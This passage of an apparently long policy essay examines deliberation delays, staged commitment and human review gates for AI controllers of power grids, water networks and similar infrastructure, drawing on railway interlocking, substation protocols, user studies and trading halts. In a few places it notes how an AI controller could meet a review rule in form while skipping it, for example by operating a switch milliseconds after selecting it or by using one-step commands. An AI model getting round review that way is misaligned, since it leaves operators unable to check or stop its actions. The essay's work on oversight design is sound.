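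The basic inequality gives the same answers. In the original case, p is 0.5, q is 1 because the forecast settles the matter, and L is the $4 million of water, so the left side is $2 million. The right side is $0.5 million, half of the $1 million of protection lost through the delay. Reversibility lowers L, and having no forecast lowers q to zero.

Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes two quantities that people often confuse. Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that one waits, and is $2 million here. The option value in Dixit and Pindyck's work on the economics of investment is the net value of waiting, which is $1.5 million. A regulator who treats the $2 million as the benefit of a delay rule, without subtracting the cost of the delay, will set delays that are too long.

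Waiting has option value only if more information is coming, such as a forecast, a simulation result or a report from a crew sent to look at a valve. The delay should end when that information arrives, since waiting four minutes for a simulation that takes five gains nothing.

The main objection to this argument is that inaction can be irreversible too. The OECD makes a related point about investment. Money spent on equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet, is as hard to recover as a lost natural resource, so both sides of a decision can be irreversible. With infrastructure, inaction often becomes irreversible as time passes. The last row of the table describes a reservoir whose gates are too small to release enough water in the time that remains. Keeping the gates shut for another hour permanently gives up most of the protection, even though waiting feels cautious.

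The objection is correct, so waiting is not a neutral choice. The decision should depend on which choice leaves more options open when the information arrives. Waiting usually does if the system is in a safe hold, and acting usually does if time is about to run out. A rule based only on whether the proposed action can be undone leaves out the options that waiting may close off.

### Delay inside a feedback loop

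The discussion so far has treated the action as a single decision, but much of a controller's work is repeated correction. It measures a quantity, adjusts something and measures again. Delay in this loop can make the system unstable, because the controller responds to old measurements and keeps correcting an error that has already disappeared.

The simplest model of this is:

x′(t) = −K·x(t−d)

Here x is the deviation from the target, x′ is its rate of change, K is the strength of the correction and d is the delay. A steady oscillation at frequency ω satisfies the equation only if ω = K and ω·d = π/2, which means K·d = π/2. Oscillations fade if K·d is smaller and grow if it is larger, so stability requires K·d < π/2. A controller with K = 0.5 per second, which corrects at a rate of half the deviation each second, is stable only if the delay is less than about 3.1 seconds.

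Suppose the pressure in a water main jumps 1 bar above its target, and a controller's corrections arrive five seconds late. The pressure stays there for five seconds, then falls by half a bar a second and reaches the target at seven seconds. The controller keeps lowering it because it is acting on readings from five seconds earlier, when the pressure was 1 bar too high. By ten seconds the pressure is 1.5 bar too low. At twelve seconds it is 2 bar too low, twice the original error, and later swings are even larger.

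The pressure begins to overshoot its target well before the stability limit, once K·d exceeds about 0.37, which for this controller means a delay of 0.74 seconds. Sensor and communication delays also count toward the stability limit, so if they already take two seconds, only about one second remains for deliberation.

Slower loops can tolerate longer delays. A controller with K = 0.5 per hour, which might suit a large reservoir, stays stable with a delay of up to about three hours. With a compulsory ten-minute wait, any controller of this type would need K below 0.16 per minute to stay stable, and below 0.04 to avoid overshoot. The reservoir controller easily meets both limits, but pressure in a main can change much faster.

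Designers can reduce the problem by having the controller predict the effect of pending corrections. But the prediction is only as accurate as the controller's model of the system, which is least reliable in unprecedented conditions.

A better arrangement puts the delay outside the loop. The controller keeps correcting the pressure at full speed with its current settings, and only a proposal to change those settings, such as a new target or a new way of running the pumps, has to wait. The running loop serves as the safe hold during the wait.

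Dispatch can become unstable in the same way when several controllers respond to the same problem. If three of them detect an overload, wait ten minutes and then each move enough power to relieve it, together they will move three times as much as needed. Each controller therefore needs access to the others' pending actions.

### Two seconds on a 50-hertz grid

Frequency control shows how little time the fastest loops allow. When a grid loses generation, the shortfall comes out of the energy stored in the spinning machines, and they slow down. If nothing else responds, the frequency at first falls at the rate:

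ΔP × f₀ / (2H)

When a grid suddenly loses generation, its frequency initially falls at a rate of ΔP × f₀ / 2H, where ΔP is the share of generation lost, f₀ is the normal frequency, and H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which the grid's stored energy could supply its full output. On a 50-hertz grid with an inertia constant of 5 seconds, losing 10 per cent of generation gives 0.1 × 50 / 10, or 0.5 hertz per second. At that rate, the frequency reaches 49 hertz in about two seconds.

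Solar panels and batteries have no heavy rotating parts, so a grid that relies on them may have less inertia. With an inertia constant of 2 seconds, the frequency would fall by 1.25 hertz per second and reach 49 hertz in 0.8 seconds.

In practice, governors and batteries start to respond during those seconds and may stop the fall. If they do not, protection systems in continental Europe begin load shedding at 49 hertz, deliberately disconnecting some customers to save the rest of the grid. No reviewer can contribute anything in two seconds, and the five-minute contingency check of the PJM grid that Li and colleagues reported would finish almost five minutes too late. With q at zero and c rising steeply, it is best to have no deliberation delay. A regulator who does not trust an AI controller at that speed should keep it out of this layer, as Zhang and colleagues do.

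### What people do with enforced time

For decisions that allow minutes, the case for waiting depends mainly on q(t), which depends on what reviewers do with the time. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which members of the public judged AI advice on small tasks. In *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, Park (2020) slowed down an algorithm that gave advice on simple visual recognition tasks. When the advice came slowly, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. In interviews, they said they used the wait to think about the task and compare their own estimate with the algorithm's.

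Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested a wait alongside two other ways to make people think. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements but misidentified the ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation at once. Others had to wait 30 seconds for it, answer before seeing it, or click a button to see it.

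When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once picked the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for those in the three forcing designs, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.66). The share who followed the wrong suggestion fell from 64 to 48 per cent (d = 0.36). The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so making people wait may have worked no better than making them press a button. People with no AI picked the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time on the same questions, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.

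Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 57 per cent with forcing and 56 per cent without. Since people did better with forcing when the AI was wrong, they probably did worse when it was right, falling from about 72 to 67 per cent, judging by the averages.

In Buçinca and colleagues' waiting design, people waited before they saw the advice, whereas a deliberation delay normally comes after it. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied a delay of this second kind in *Deciding Fast and Slow*. They asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a course, with an AI prediction on the screen, and held them on each question for 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds. In eight questions, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction. People rejected these false predictions 48 per cent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25.

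On the other questions, the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, but people disagreed with it only about 10 per cent of the time, however long they had. Extra time helped people only when they already had the relevant knowledge. It may therefore help less when a controller does something unprecedented, since the reviewer may never have seen anything like it either.

Rastogi and colleagues then gave 479 people a harder version, in which the AI lacked some of the facts that the participants could see. Some groups got 25 seconds when the AI had low confidence and 10 seconds when it had high confidence. Overall accuracy was between 61 and 62 per cent in every group, including people working alone (61.9 per cent). The timing made a difference only on questions where the AI was wrong and had low confidence, and only if people knew its confidence level. The group with both the timing and the confidence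 level got 43.8 per cent of these questions right, compared with 36 to 38 per cent in the other AI-assisted groups and 61.8 per cent among people working alone.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of the extra time from that of the explanation. But people who got the longer times without an explanation also agreed less often with the AI when it was confident, perhaps because the long pauses made it seem unreliable. A control room should therefore tell the reviewer why it is holding an action, since a countdown alone would not show the reviewer what to look for. For instance, it could say that nobody has opened this line before with a transformer out of service.

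A deliberation delay that ends in automatic action puts the reviewer under a timer, which may even make the review worse. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had 316 people choose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying rules on the screen. When people saw the AI's advice first, they accepted wrong or second-best advice 41 per cent of the time with no clock in view and 59 per cent with timers running.

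An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 people who alternated between timed and untimed periods, found no significant rise, apparently because people who had worked against the clock kept hurrying after it was removed. Grid dispatchers who spend a shift on fifteen-minute cycles might likewise rush through a thirty-minute review. Held actions would probably also get less scrutiny each if several were waiting at once. *Algorithm Reliance* describes a laboratory experiment in which a heavier workload made people more willing to follow an algorithm's advice.

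Asking people to decide before they saw the advice reduced the effect of time pressure. When timed, those who answered first accepted bad advice 44 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for those who didn't, and took 55 seconds per question, compared with 41. A control room could do the same by showing the reviewer the overload, asking what they would do, and only then revealing the controller's plan. This would use some of the available time, but it would give the reviewer an independent answer to compare with the plan.

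Requiring more effort from people does not always improve their decisions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested ways of warning people about a chatbot that steered them towards poor choices while they planned a trip and a presentation. A warning at the moment of the bad advice cut compliance with it from 71.7 to 53.7 per cent. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, compliance was not detectably lower than with no warning. The experiment had only 30 people in each of its five groups and could have missed a small benefit, but the result gives designers a reason to test compulsory written justifications before requiring them.

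A wait can also change how much people trust a plan without making them check it. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, delayed a chatbot's answers to 240 people by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful than those who waited longer, but prompting, editing and copying did not differ with the delay. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, found that people trusted an algorithm's predictions less when they came slowly. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied 324,029 conversations on a French government site for comparing chatbots and found no detectable increase in votes for slower answers. Each doubling of the wait lowered the chance of a follow-up question by 1.3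 percentage points.

The disagreement about trust matters less than it seems, because a waiting period set by a regulator doesn't show how carefully the AI worked. The interface should make clear that the rule imposed the wait. Chen and colleagues' finding that people asked fewer follow-up questions after sitting idle matters more in practice, because such questions are one way to check an answer. Reviewers should therefore be able to see and question the plan as soon as the delay begins.

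### What this implies for q(t)

In the experiments by Buçinca, Rastogi and Swaroop and their colleagues, the better conditions raised the rate at which people rejected bad advice by 16 to 19 percentage points, to between 52 and 67 per cent. Whether q should be the full rejection rate or only the gain depends on whether anyone would review the action without the delay. If an AI controller acts on its own, like the agent in Xinchang, nobody would, so the full rate applies and a q of 0.5 is plausible. If an operator already reviews every plan, as in Hangzhou, the delay adds only the gain. With a gain of 18 points, the wait in the first example is worth $180,000 instead of $500,000, which covers 18 minutes at $10,000 a minute. A compulsory delay is therefore worth considerably more when the controller acts on its own than when it advises an operator.

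These rates may be higher than a control room would see. The AI advice in the three experiments was wrong or second-best between 25 and 42 per cent of the time, so participants had good reason to stay alert. A reviewer who meets one bad plan in fifty has much less reason to. On the other hand, trained dispatchers know their grid far better than the participants knew their tasks, and would have minutes instead of seconds to decide.

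When bad plans are rare, wrongly rejecting good ones matters more. Suppose the delay leads reviewers to stop an extra 16 per cent of bad plans and an extra 5 per cent of good ones, roughly as the results of Buçinca and colleagues suggest. If 2 per cent of plans are bad, then out of 10,000 plans the delay stops 32 more bad ones and 490 more good ones. For the delay to break even, letting a bad plan through would have to do about 15 times as much harm as blocking a good one, not counting any harm from the wait itself. A plan that could cause a blackout easily meets that threshold, but one that risks only some extra congestion may not.

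Operators can measure q(t), the chance that a reviewer catches a flawed plan within t minutes, for their own staff instead of relying on studies of unrelated tasks. In a simulator, they can mix plans with known flaws into a stream of sound ones, give reviewers two, five or fifteen minutes, and record how many flawed and sound plans they stop. They would need about 90 flawed plans at each review time to distinguish a true detection rate of 30 per cent from one of 50 per cent. If reviewers catch no more flawed plans in fifteen minutes than in five, the extra ten minutes lengthen the delay without improving detection.

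## Committing to an action in stages

In staged commitment, an AI controller carries out a small part of an action and observes the effect before continuing or reversing. This can sometimes provide information that the controller would otherwise have to wait for from a forecast or simulation.

Suppose a grid controller could relieve an overloaded line by moving 30 megawatts of demand to a neighbouring substation along a route nobody has used before. A deliberation delay would hold the whole plan while a reviewer studied it. With staging, the controller could move 5 megawatts immediately and compare the resulting flows with its prediction, which would expose a wrong assumption in its model. The smaller move would also slow the line's heating, leaving more time to decide on the rest.

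When the controller declares the whole plan at the start, it should also declare which sensor readings would make it stop. Anyone who set those limits later could choose them to fit what the sensors had already shown.

### Three conditions for staging

Staged commitment works only if the first stage is reversible, it reveals whether the whole action will work, and every intermediate state is safe.

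Reversing an action has to be quick enough to prevent the harm. A controller can reopen a switch within a minute, but a large steam turbine that it has shut down may take hours to restart. Some effects also remain after the action is reversed. For example, closing a valve does not resettle the sediment that the extra flow stirred up.

A small stage may reveal little about the whole action if the system's response is not proportional to the size of the change. Voltage at the far end of a long line falls gradually as demand rises, then collapses once demand passes a certain point. Moving 5 megawatts successfully is therefore weak evidence that moving 30 will also succeed. If engineers suspect such a threshold, the later stages should be smaller than the early ones, so that each goes only slightly beyond what the last one tested.

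Intermediate states can be unsafe even when the final state is safe. Suppose lines A, B and C share 240 megawatts of supply to a town equally, and each can carry 125. A controller plans to replace A and B with two new lines, D and E. The final state is N-1 secure, because if one of the three lines failed, the other two would each carry 120 megawatts. But if the controller disconnects A and B before connecting D and E, line C has to carry all 240 megawatts, almost twice its limit.

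The four switching operations can take place in 24 orders, all ending in the same state. Four of these orders overload line C in this way. Another 12 leave the town on two lines for a time, which is within limits, but if either line failed, the other would be overloaded. Only eight keep the town N-1 secure throughout. A program can find them easily because there are just 14 possible intermediate states to check.

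Engineers already plan this way when restoring supply after a fault. The method in *Switching Device-Cognizant Sequential Distribution System Restoration* (2020) first calculates the final position of every switch, then looks for a sequence that reaches it with at most one operation per step, checking the limits at every step. It also accounts for what each device can do. Some switches must not operate while live, so the sequence has to cut their power first.

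### How long to hold each stage

In a hypothetical water network, an AI controller is switching a district from an old source to a new one. It opens the new source's valve in stages to give 5, 20, 50 and then 100 per cent of the supply, holding each stage for 10 minutes, and turns down the old source to keep the total flow constant. Water takes 40 minutes to travel from the valve to the first quality sensor.

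| Time | New water at the valve | New water at the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | 5% | 0% |
| 09:10 | 20% | 0% |
| 09:20 | 50% | 0% |
| 09:30 | 100% | 0% |
| 09:40 | 100% | 5% |
| 10:10 | 100% | 100% |

The controller decides to continue three times, each time using readings from the old water. When the sensor first detects the new water, the valve has been fully open for 10 minutes. If the new water is discoloured and the controller switches back at 09:40, the pipes already contain as much of it as 17.5 minutes of full supply would deliver.

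With 45-minute holds, the controller would get the same warning at 09:40 while still at 5 per cent, and the pipes would contain only 2 minutes' worth. But a successful change would reach 100 per cent at 11:15 instead of 09:30.

A pressure gauge would not have helped. It would have responded almost immediately, because pressure changes travel through a metal main at roughly a kilometre a second, but it would have shown normal pressure at every stage. Each hold has to last at least as long as the slowest harmful effect takes to reach a sensor that can detect it.

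The effect also has to stand out from ordinary variation. Suppose the complete change would raise turbidity, a measure of cloudiness, by 2 units, and single readings typically vary by 0.3. A 5 per cent stage would raise it by only 0.1, too little to see in one reading. Averaging 36 independent readings would reduce the variation to 0.05, but at one reading a minute, this would extend the hold from 40 minutes to about 76. Going straight to 20 per cent would raise turbidity by 0.4, which is much easier to detect, but would expose customers to four times as much of the new water.

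### Approach locking on railways

Some infrastructure has equipment that enforces waits, so that nobody can skip them in a hurry. If a railway signaller changes the route in front of a train whose driver has already seen a signal to proceed, turning the signal red is not enough. The train might be too close to stop and could reach the points, the movable rails at a junction, as they shift.

Approach locking prevents this. The Australian Rail Track Corporation's standard *Signalling Locking and Train Dynamics* (2015) describes the sequence. Before a signal clears, the interlocking (the equipment that prevents conflicting movements) locks the points along the route. Approach locking takes effect once an approaching driver could have seen the signal, or an earlier one that depends on it. The signaller can still turn the signal back to red immediately, but doing so starts a timer, and the points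 stay locked until it expires.

The standard time is 240 seconds for running signals, which control main movements, and 30 seconds for ground signals used in shunting. Low-speed subsidiary signals with their own lock can have 60 seconds. For comparison, a train travelling at 30 metres a second and braking at 0.25 metres per second squared needs 120 seconds and 1,800 metres to stop. ARTC lengthens the time where signals are far apart, because a train may then take longer to stop.

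The lock can release early if it is no longer needed. If the train passes the signal normally, another lock holds the points while the train runs over them. If no train is approaching, the signaller can cancel the route without waiting. Transport for NSW's *Quick Release of Approach Locking* also allows release on proof that no train is approaching, as an alternative to waiting long enough for a train to stop.

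British engineers adjusted the wait as they gained experience. RSSB's *Approach Locking* (1979) made release times depend on the spacing of signals, and the 1988 revision shortened them for major stations and critical junctions, where a locked route presumably holds up the most trains. The 1992 version gives the underlying test as reasonable assurance that the train has either stopped at the signal or passed it onto track where its presence locks the points.

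US federal regulations in the eCFR make a wait compulsory for signals that let trains proceed faster than restricted speed. These signals must have either approach locking or time locking, which applies whether or not a train is near. Railroads must test the timers at least once a year and keep them to at least 90 per cent of the set interval, so a 240-second timer could run no shorter than 216 seconds. The regulations also prohibit an automatic interlocking from changing an established route if its track circuit stops detecting a train for five seconds or less.

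Approach locking lets the protective half of the action, turning the signal red, happen at once and delays only the dangerous half, moving the points. A rule for AI controllers could copy this division. The delay in approach locking is for the train to stop, not for anyone to deliberate, so engineers can calculate how long it should be, whereas no formula gives the time a person needs to understand an unfamiliar switching plan.

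### Select-before-operate in substations

Substations often use two messages to operate a switch, and only the second has a physical effect. DNP3 is a communication protocol used mainly by utilities such as electricity and water companies, according to the DNP Users Group's *A DNP3 Protocol Primer* (2005). To open a breaker over DNP3, the control centre first sends a "select" message that identifies the output. The device arms that output and sends a reply. Rockwell Automation's *DNP3 Application Layer function codes* specifies that the device must not activate the output until a matching request arrives.

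Schneider Electric's *Configure the DNP3-Specific Control Properties on DNP3 Output Points* describes control software that must receive a valid reply before sending the "operate" message. If that message arrives after the device's arming timer has expired, the device rejects it, and Inductive Automation's *system.dnp3* lists a specific error code for this case. ManualsLib's *DNP Ethernet Protocol Settings* gives a timer of 10 seconds for one protective relay.

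IEC 61850, an international standard for substation communication, has a similar procedure. WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 control model* explains that selecting a switch reserves it for one sender until a timeout, so two control systems cannot operate it at once. The timeout on one motor protection relay can be between 0.5 and 60 seconds, according to ManualsLib's *The IEC 61850 Configurator*. A substation equipment manual on ManualsLib gives select-before-operate with "enhanced security" as the normal setting for breakers, disconnectors and grounding switches. With enhanced security, the device also reports whether the operation succeeded, according to Schneider Electric's *Control Models*.

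This procedure guards against a garbled message or the wrong switch, but it does not test whether opening the switch is a good idea. Its timer also sets a maximum interval, whereas a deliberation delay needs a minimum. An AI controller could comply by sending the operate message milliseconds after the reply. The selection would expire during a five-minute review between the select and operate messages, so the review has to come before both.

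IEC 61850 has two other services that come closer to a deliberation delay. One performs a command at a set later time, and the other cancels a command before it takes effect. Together they would let a controller announce an action, leave time for review and proceed unless somebody objected. Utilities would still have to disable one-step commands, which both standards allow, because a controller could use them to skip the review.

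Devices could in principle apply this only to AI. Corna and Oliveira (2025), in *Benefits of Implementing Control Authority in Substation Automation Systems*, explain that each IEC 61850 command carries a code showing where it came from and whether an operator or an automatic system issued it. In one of their tests, a device set to accept commands only from its own bay, the local group of equipment around one circuit, executed commands from both the operator's panel and the automatic controller there, and blocked those from the wider substation and the remote control centre. The permissions in this test depended on location, but the code would also let a device treat automatic commands differently. The code would not identify an AI plan that a dispatcher had forwarded without much thought, because the command would be marked as the dispatcher's.

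### Reconnection delays for small generators

After a power cut, rooftop solar panels and other small generators neither reconnect immediately nor return to full output in one step. The US standard IEEE 1547-2018, whose text BIS, India's standards bureau, reproduces, combines a wait with staged commitment. The default sequence is:

1. The grid's voltage returns to between 91.7 and 105 per cent of normal and its frequency to between 59.5 and 60.1 hertz.
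2. The generator waits at least 300 seconds. The grid operator can set this delay anywhere from 0 to 600 seconds.
3. The generator raises its output gradually over another 300 seconds, with no single step above 20 per cent of its rated power.

Disconnection is much faster. When the operator withdraws a generator's permission to run, the generator must stop supplying the grid within two seconds. As with approach locking, the protective action happens quickly and the delay applies only to the action that might cause trouble.

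Fixed delays can strain the grid when many devices follow them. NERC's *Bulk Power System Reliability Perspectives on the Adoption of IEEE 1547-2018* (2023) explains that when power returns to a district, air conditioners and water heaters that normally switch on at different times may all start together, while the small generators are still waiting to reconnect. Suppose a district normally uses 10 megawatts and generates 4 of them locally, so it draws 6 from the grid. If demand after the outage is 13 megawatts, the grid has to supply all 13 for at least five minutes, more than twice the usual amount.

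Most older generators then return almost at once, which NERC warns can destabilise wide-area restoration. In the example, 4 megawatts would return nearly together, whereas the newer standard's gradual increase would add them over five minutes, at 0.8 megawatts a minute. Where a site's generators total less than 500 kilovolt-amperes, each can instead add a random delay of up to 300 seconds and then return at full power, which has much the same effect across a neighbourhood.

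If AI controllers all wait the same length of time, they could all respond to the same problem at once, as when three controllers all relieved one overload. Randomizing the waits or having each controller respond in stages would help, but either would make the last controller finish later.

### Staging an AI agent's authority

Operators can also give an AI agent authority in stages. Zhang and colleagues' A-CPES framework of August 2026 describes a way to do this. All the agent's functions run from the start, and only the human gate moves. This gate is the point at which a person can stop the agent's output from taking effect, and it has five possible positions.

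| Position of the gate | What the person does | Time scale | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-I, observation | Nothing to approve, since the agent takes no outside action | Any | Watching the system |
| M-II, advisory | Checks every output | Hours to days | Day-ahead plans, outage schedules |
| M-III, approval | Checks at selected points | Minutes to hours | Same-day dispatch |
| M-IV, envelope | Sets limits and deals with breaches | Seconds to minutes | Voltage control, battery scheduling |
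| M-V, negotiation | Audits afterwards | The financial settlement cycle | Deals with groups of small generators |

The choice depends on how much information the decision needs from different parts of the system, how hard an error would be to reverse, and how long a person has to react. Zhang and colleagues put same-day dispatch at M-III because people have minutes to respond and can partly correct a mistake in the next cycle.

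M-V is a poor fit for staging. A signed commitment to another company cannot be withdrawn, yet under M-V humans review it only after it is signed. The framework compensates with a quota on what the agent may promise and a ledger that matches each promise to a real source of power that hasn't been counted twice. Those measures could stop an agent from selling the same battery capacity twice, but not from agreeing to a bad price.

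A separate scale, from A0 to A5, determines how much the agent may do. A0 means no agent. Each higher level requires its own evidence.

| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Read approved data | Complete source labels and a record that staff can replay |
| A2 | Advise on approved types of problem | Explicable reasons why staff accepted or rejected its advice |
| A3 | Propose relaxing certain limits, without acting | In rare conditions, choices that reflect the limits' physical importance |
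| A4 | Act within limits on the whole sequence and on its commitments | Compliance at every step and no conflicting commitments |
| A5 | Exercise all these powers under supervision | Records of staff takeovers across rare conditions |

According to the framework, a plan can end in a safe state yet pass through an unsafe one, so A4 requires evidence about the entire sequence. An agent would not qualify if one of its plans had overloaded line C along the way, even if all its plans ended safely.

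Reversibility depends on staff, because an operator can reduce an agent's authority only if the staff can still do the agent's work. A4 and A5 therefore require the withdrawal drills described earlier. Zhang and colleagues model these on the drills that utilities already hold for equipment failures.

It is harder to know whether good behaviour at one level predicts good behaviour at the next. The framework relies on evidence from rare conditions, which takes a long time to collect. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent fails in fewer than one severe storm in 20, an operator needs about 60 storms without a failure. With four storms a year, that would take 15 years, and the agent would have to be revalidated if its memory or tools changed in that time. Most of the evidence would therefore have to come from simulators, although Zhang and colleagues list gaps between simulation and reality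 among the failures they expect.

A-CPES is a proposal without field trials, and the failures it lists are predictions. One of its main claims also looks too strong. Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent needs all its functions to be useful, and that one that stops at a plan leaves people to turn the plan into safe commands. But Hangzhou's assistant stops at a plan and still saves dispatchers time. A utility could therefore start with a few functions, as the team at South China University of Technology proposes, and learn whether they work before building a complete agent.

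### Actions that cannot be staged

Some actions cannot be carried out in stages. A circuit breaker that connects a generator to the grid is either open or closed, so engineers rely on a check immediately before closing it. For generators above 1,500 kilovolt-amperes, the IEEE standard allows the generator to differ from the grid by at most 0.1 hertz in frequency, 3 per cent in voltage and 10 degrees in phase angle, which measures how far apart the two alternating voltages are in their cycles.

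These limits allow only a short pause between the check and the action. With a frequency difference of 0.1 hertz, the phase angle changes by 36 degrees a second, so it is within 10 degrees of a match for only about 0.56 of every ten seconds. If a reviewer confirmed the match and the breaker closed three seconds later, the angle would have changed by 108 degrees, and closing could damage the generator. Automatic equipment therefore has to time the closing, though a person can review the decision to connect.

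In other cases a halfway point exists but is more dangerous than either extreme. Railway points are safe when fully set to the left or the right, but a train crossing half-moved points may derail. The US rules in the eCFR require the signal before a hand-operated switch to show its most restrictive aspect if points facing the train are open by a quarter of an inch. They allow a proceed signal at a movable bridge only after the bridge is locked and its rails are aligned to within three-eighths of an inch. A controller that moved the points a tenth of the way as a test would create the hazard that these rules prevent.

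Many high-voltage disconnectors cannot interrupt a heavy current, so opening one even slightly under load can draw an arc across the gap. The safe method is to stop the current with a circuit breaker and then open the disconnector fully. This sequence has stages, but each device completes its movement before the next one starts.

An action that cannot be split into stages on one device may still be staged across many. A water utility that wants to change the control program in 40 pumping stations can begin with one, much as companies release software in phases. The test is informative only if that station resembles the others and does not depend on them. One station may be able to draw more water from a shared main without trouble, while 40 doing so together could empty it.

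If an action cannot be divided, the remaining option is to delay it for deliberation, provided the system has a safe hold. The reviewer can use the time to run a simulation or examine a similar action elsewhere, and the controller can prepare everything up to the irreversible step. For example, the controller can start the generator and bring it to the right speed and voltage with the breaker open, so the operator loses only some fuel if the reviewer objects.

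## Trading halts

Stock exchanges have used compulsory pauses since 1988, and economists have studied the effects in detail. A trading halt, or circuit breaker, stops buying and selling for a set time after prices move by a set amount. Like a deliberation delay, it gives people or machines time to check a situation before they act. However, traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins, and a deliberation delay for AI controllers could have a similar unwanted effect.

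### What each pause is for

US exchanges adopted trading halts after the Dow Jones index of large companies fell 22.6 per cent on 19 October 1987, according to a notice from the markets regulator (SEC, 2021). The current rule uses a broader index, the S&P 500. *Stock market circuit breakers*, a guide for investors, gives the thresholds. A fall of 7 per cent from the previous day's close stops share trading across the country for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 per cent stops it for another 15. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m., shortly before the market closes. A fall of 20 per cent at any time ends trading for the day.

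The 15-minute pauses are meant for human traders. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, says in Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that regulators wanted traders to gather information instead of selling in a panic.

Price bands do a similar job for single shares. The LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains that computers average a share's price over the previous five minutes and set limits around that average. For shares above $3, the limits are 5 per cent either way for large companies and 10 per cent for most others. A large company's share averaging $25 can therefore trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest price any seller will accept drops to $23.75, trading in the share pauses for five minutes unless a buyer takes the offer or the seller withdraws it within 15 seconds.

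In 2025, US shares entered the 15-second countdown to a trading pause 97,195 times, and only 11 per cent of those countdowns led to a pause. Fifteen seconds was enough to separate most brief disturbances from lasting ones. A rule for AI controllers could work the same way. A machine would check every flagged action for a few seconds, and a person would do a longer review only of those that failed the check.

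The shortest pause came during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9 per cent between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and recovered within minutes. One danger in such a fall is that stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a chosen level, can each push the price low enough to trigger the next. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) had software to interrupt this chain of sales in S&P 500 futures, contracts whose value follows the index. At 2:45:28, after the main contract had fallen 5 per cent in about four and a half minutes, the software stopped trading in it for five seconds.

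FIA, a futures industry body, explains that the pause let new orders arrive and match the waiting stop-loss orders. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure eased, buying interest grew and prices stabilised. Five seconds is too short for a person to reconsider what the market is worth, so the pause must mainly have served trading programs. It also left the market fragile, with far fewer orders waiting to trade than before. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

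### Thresholds that went out of date

The first US thresholds for halting trading, set in 1988, were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, then equal to 12 and 19 per cent. The lower threshold was later raised to 350 points, but the index had risen so much that by October 1997 this was a fall of only 4.5 per cent. On 27 October, a 350-point fall stopped trading for half an hour. Prices fell again after trading resumed, and within 24 minutes they reached the second threshold, by then 550 points, which closed the market for the day.

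SEC staff noted that the market had fallen by 4.54 per cent or more on 11 earlier days since 1945, and found little evidence that it had been running out of buyers. Many in the industry thought that the second threshold had added to the selling, because it was so close to the first and reaching it would close the market for the day. Exchanges then moved the thresholds to 10, 20 and 30 per cent. These were too high to stop trading in 2010, when the Dow fell by just under 10 per cent. The 10 per cent halt could not have helped anyway, because it did not apply after 2:30 p.m. The present thresholds date from the reforms that followed.

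A waiting rule with a fixed trigger would go out of date in the same way. Suppose it delays any switching plan that moves more than 50 megawatts. That is half of demand in a district that uses 100 megawatts, but only a quarter if the district grows to 200, so the rule would delay more and more routine work.

### Evidence for and against a magnet effect

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) argues that an approaching halt can speed up the fall that triggers it. Traders call this the magnet effect. An earlier version (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) explains the effect by modelling the same market with and without a halt. In the model, optimistic investors have borrowed money to buy extra shares. They can sell if prices fall while the market is open, but they can't sell during a halt, and a further drop could leave them unable to repay. They therefore sell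 as the threshold approaches, and the price has to fall far enough to attract buyers who are more pessimistic. This brings the halt closer and gives the remaining borrowers more reason to sell.

Chen and colleagues compared the model with trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020, measuring how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. As the distance shrank, trading increased, further falls became more likely and volatility rose at an accelerating rate, Vereckey reports. This fits the model, but steep falls tend to be volatile even without a halt, so it is hard to tell from the futures data alone how much the halt contributed. In their 2024 paper, Chen and colleagues also conclude that halts can make investors better or worse off overall, because they restrain irrational speculation but also stop people from trading to share risk.

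*Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 short interruptions on two European exchanges and found the opposite of a rush to trade before the pause. Trading became less aggressive and prices less volatile as the threshold approached, and before interruptions on the way down, prices even began to recover. The result was the same whether or not the exchange had disclosed its price limits, although a rush to trade should have been stronger where traders knew the threshold.

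The UK financial regulator, by contrast, found that trading and volatility rose just before halts in London, according to Markets Media's *FCA* (2017). But the regulator had chosen cases of sudden, sharp falls, which would have been volatile without any halt.

Chen and Clapham may both be right, because they studied different pauses. When trading in one share stops for a few minutes, traders can still sell others. A market-wide halt leaves them almost no way to get out of the market, and one that lasts until the next day also exposes them to whatever happens overnight. The incentive to rush to trade before a pause should be greatest when the pause is long, covers many shares and is hard to get around.

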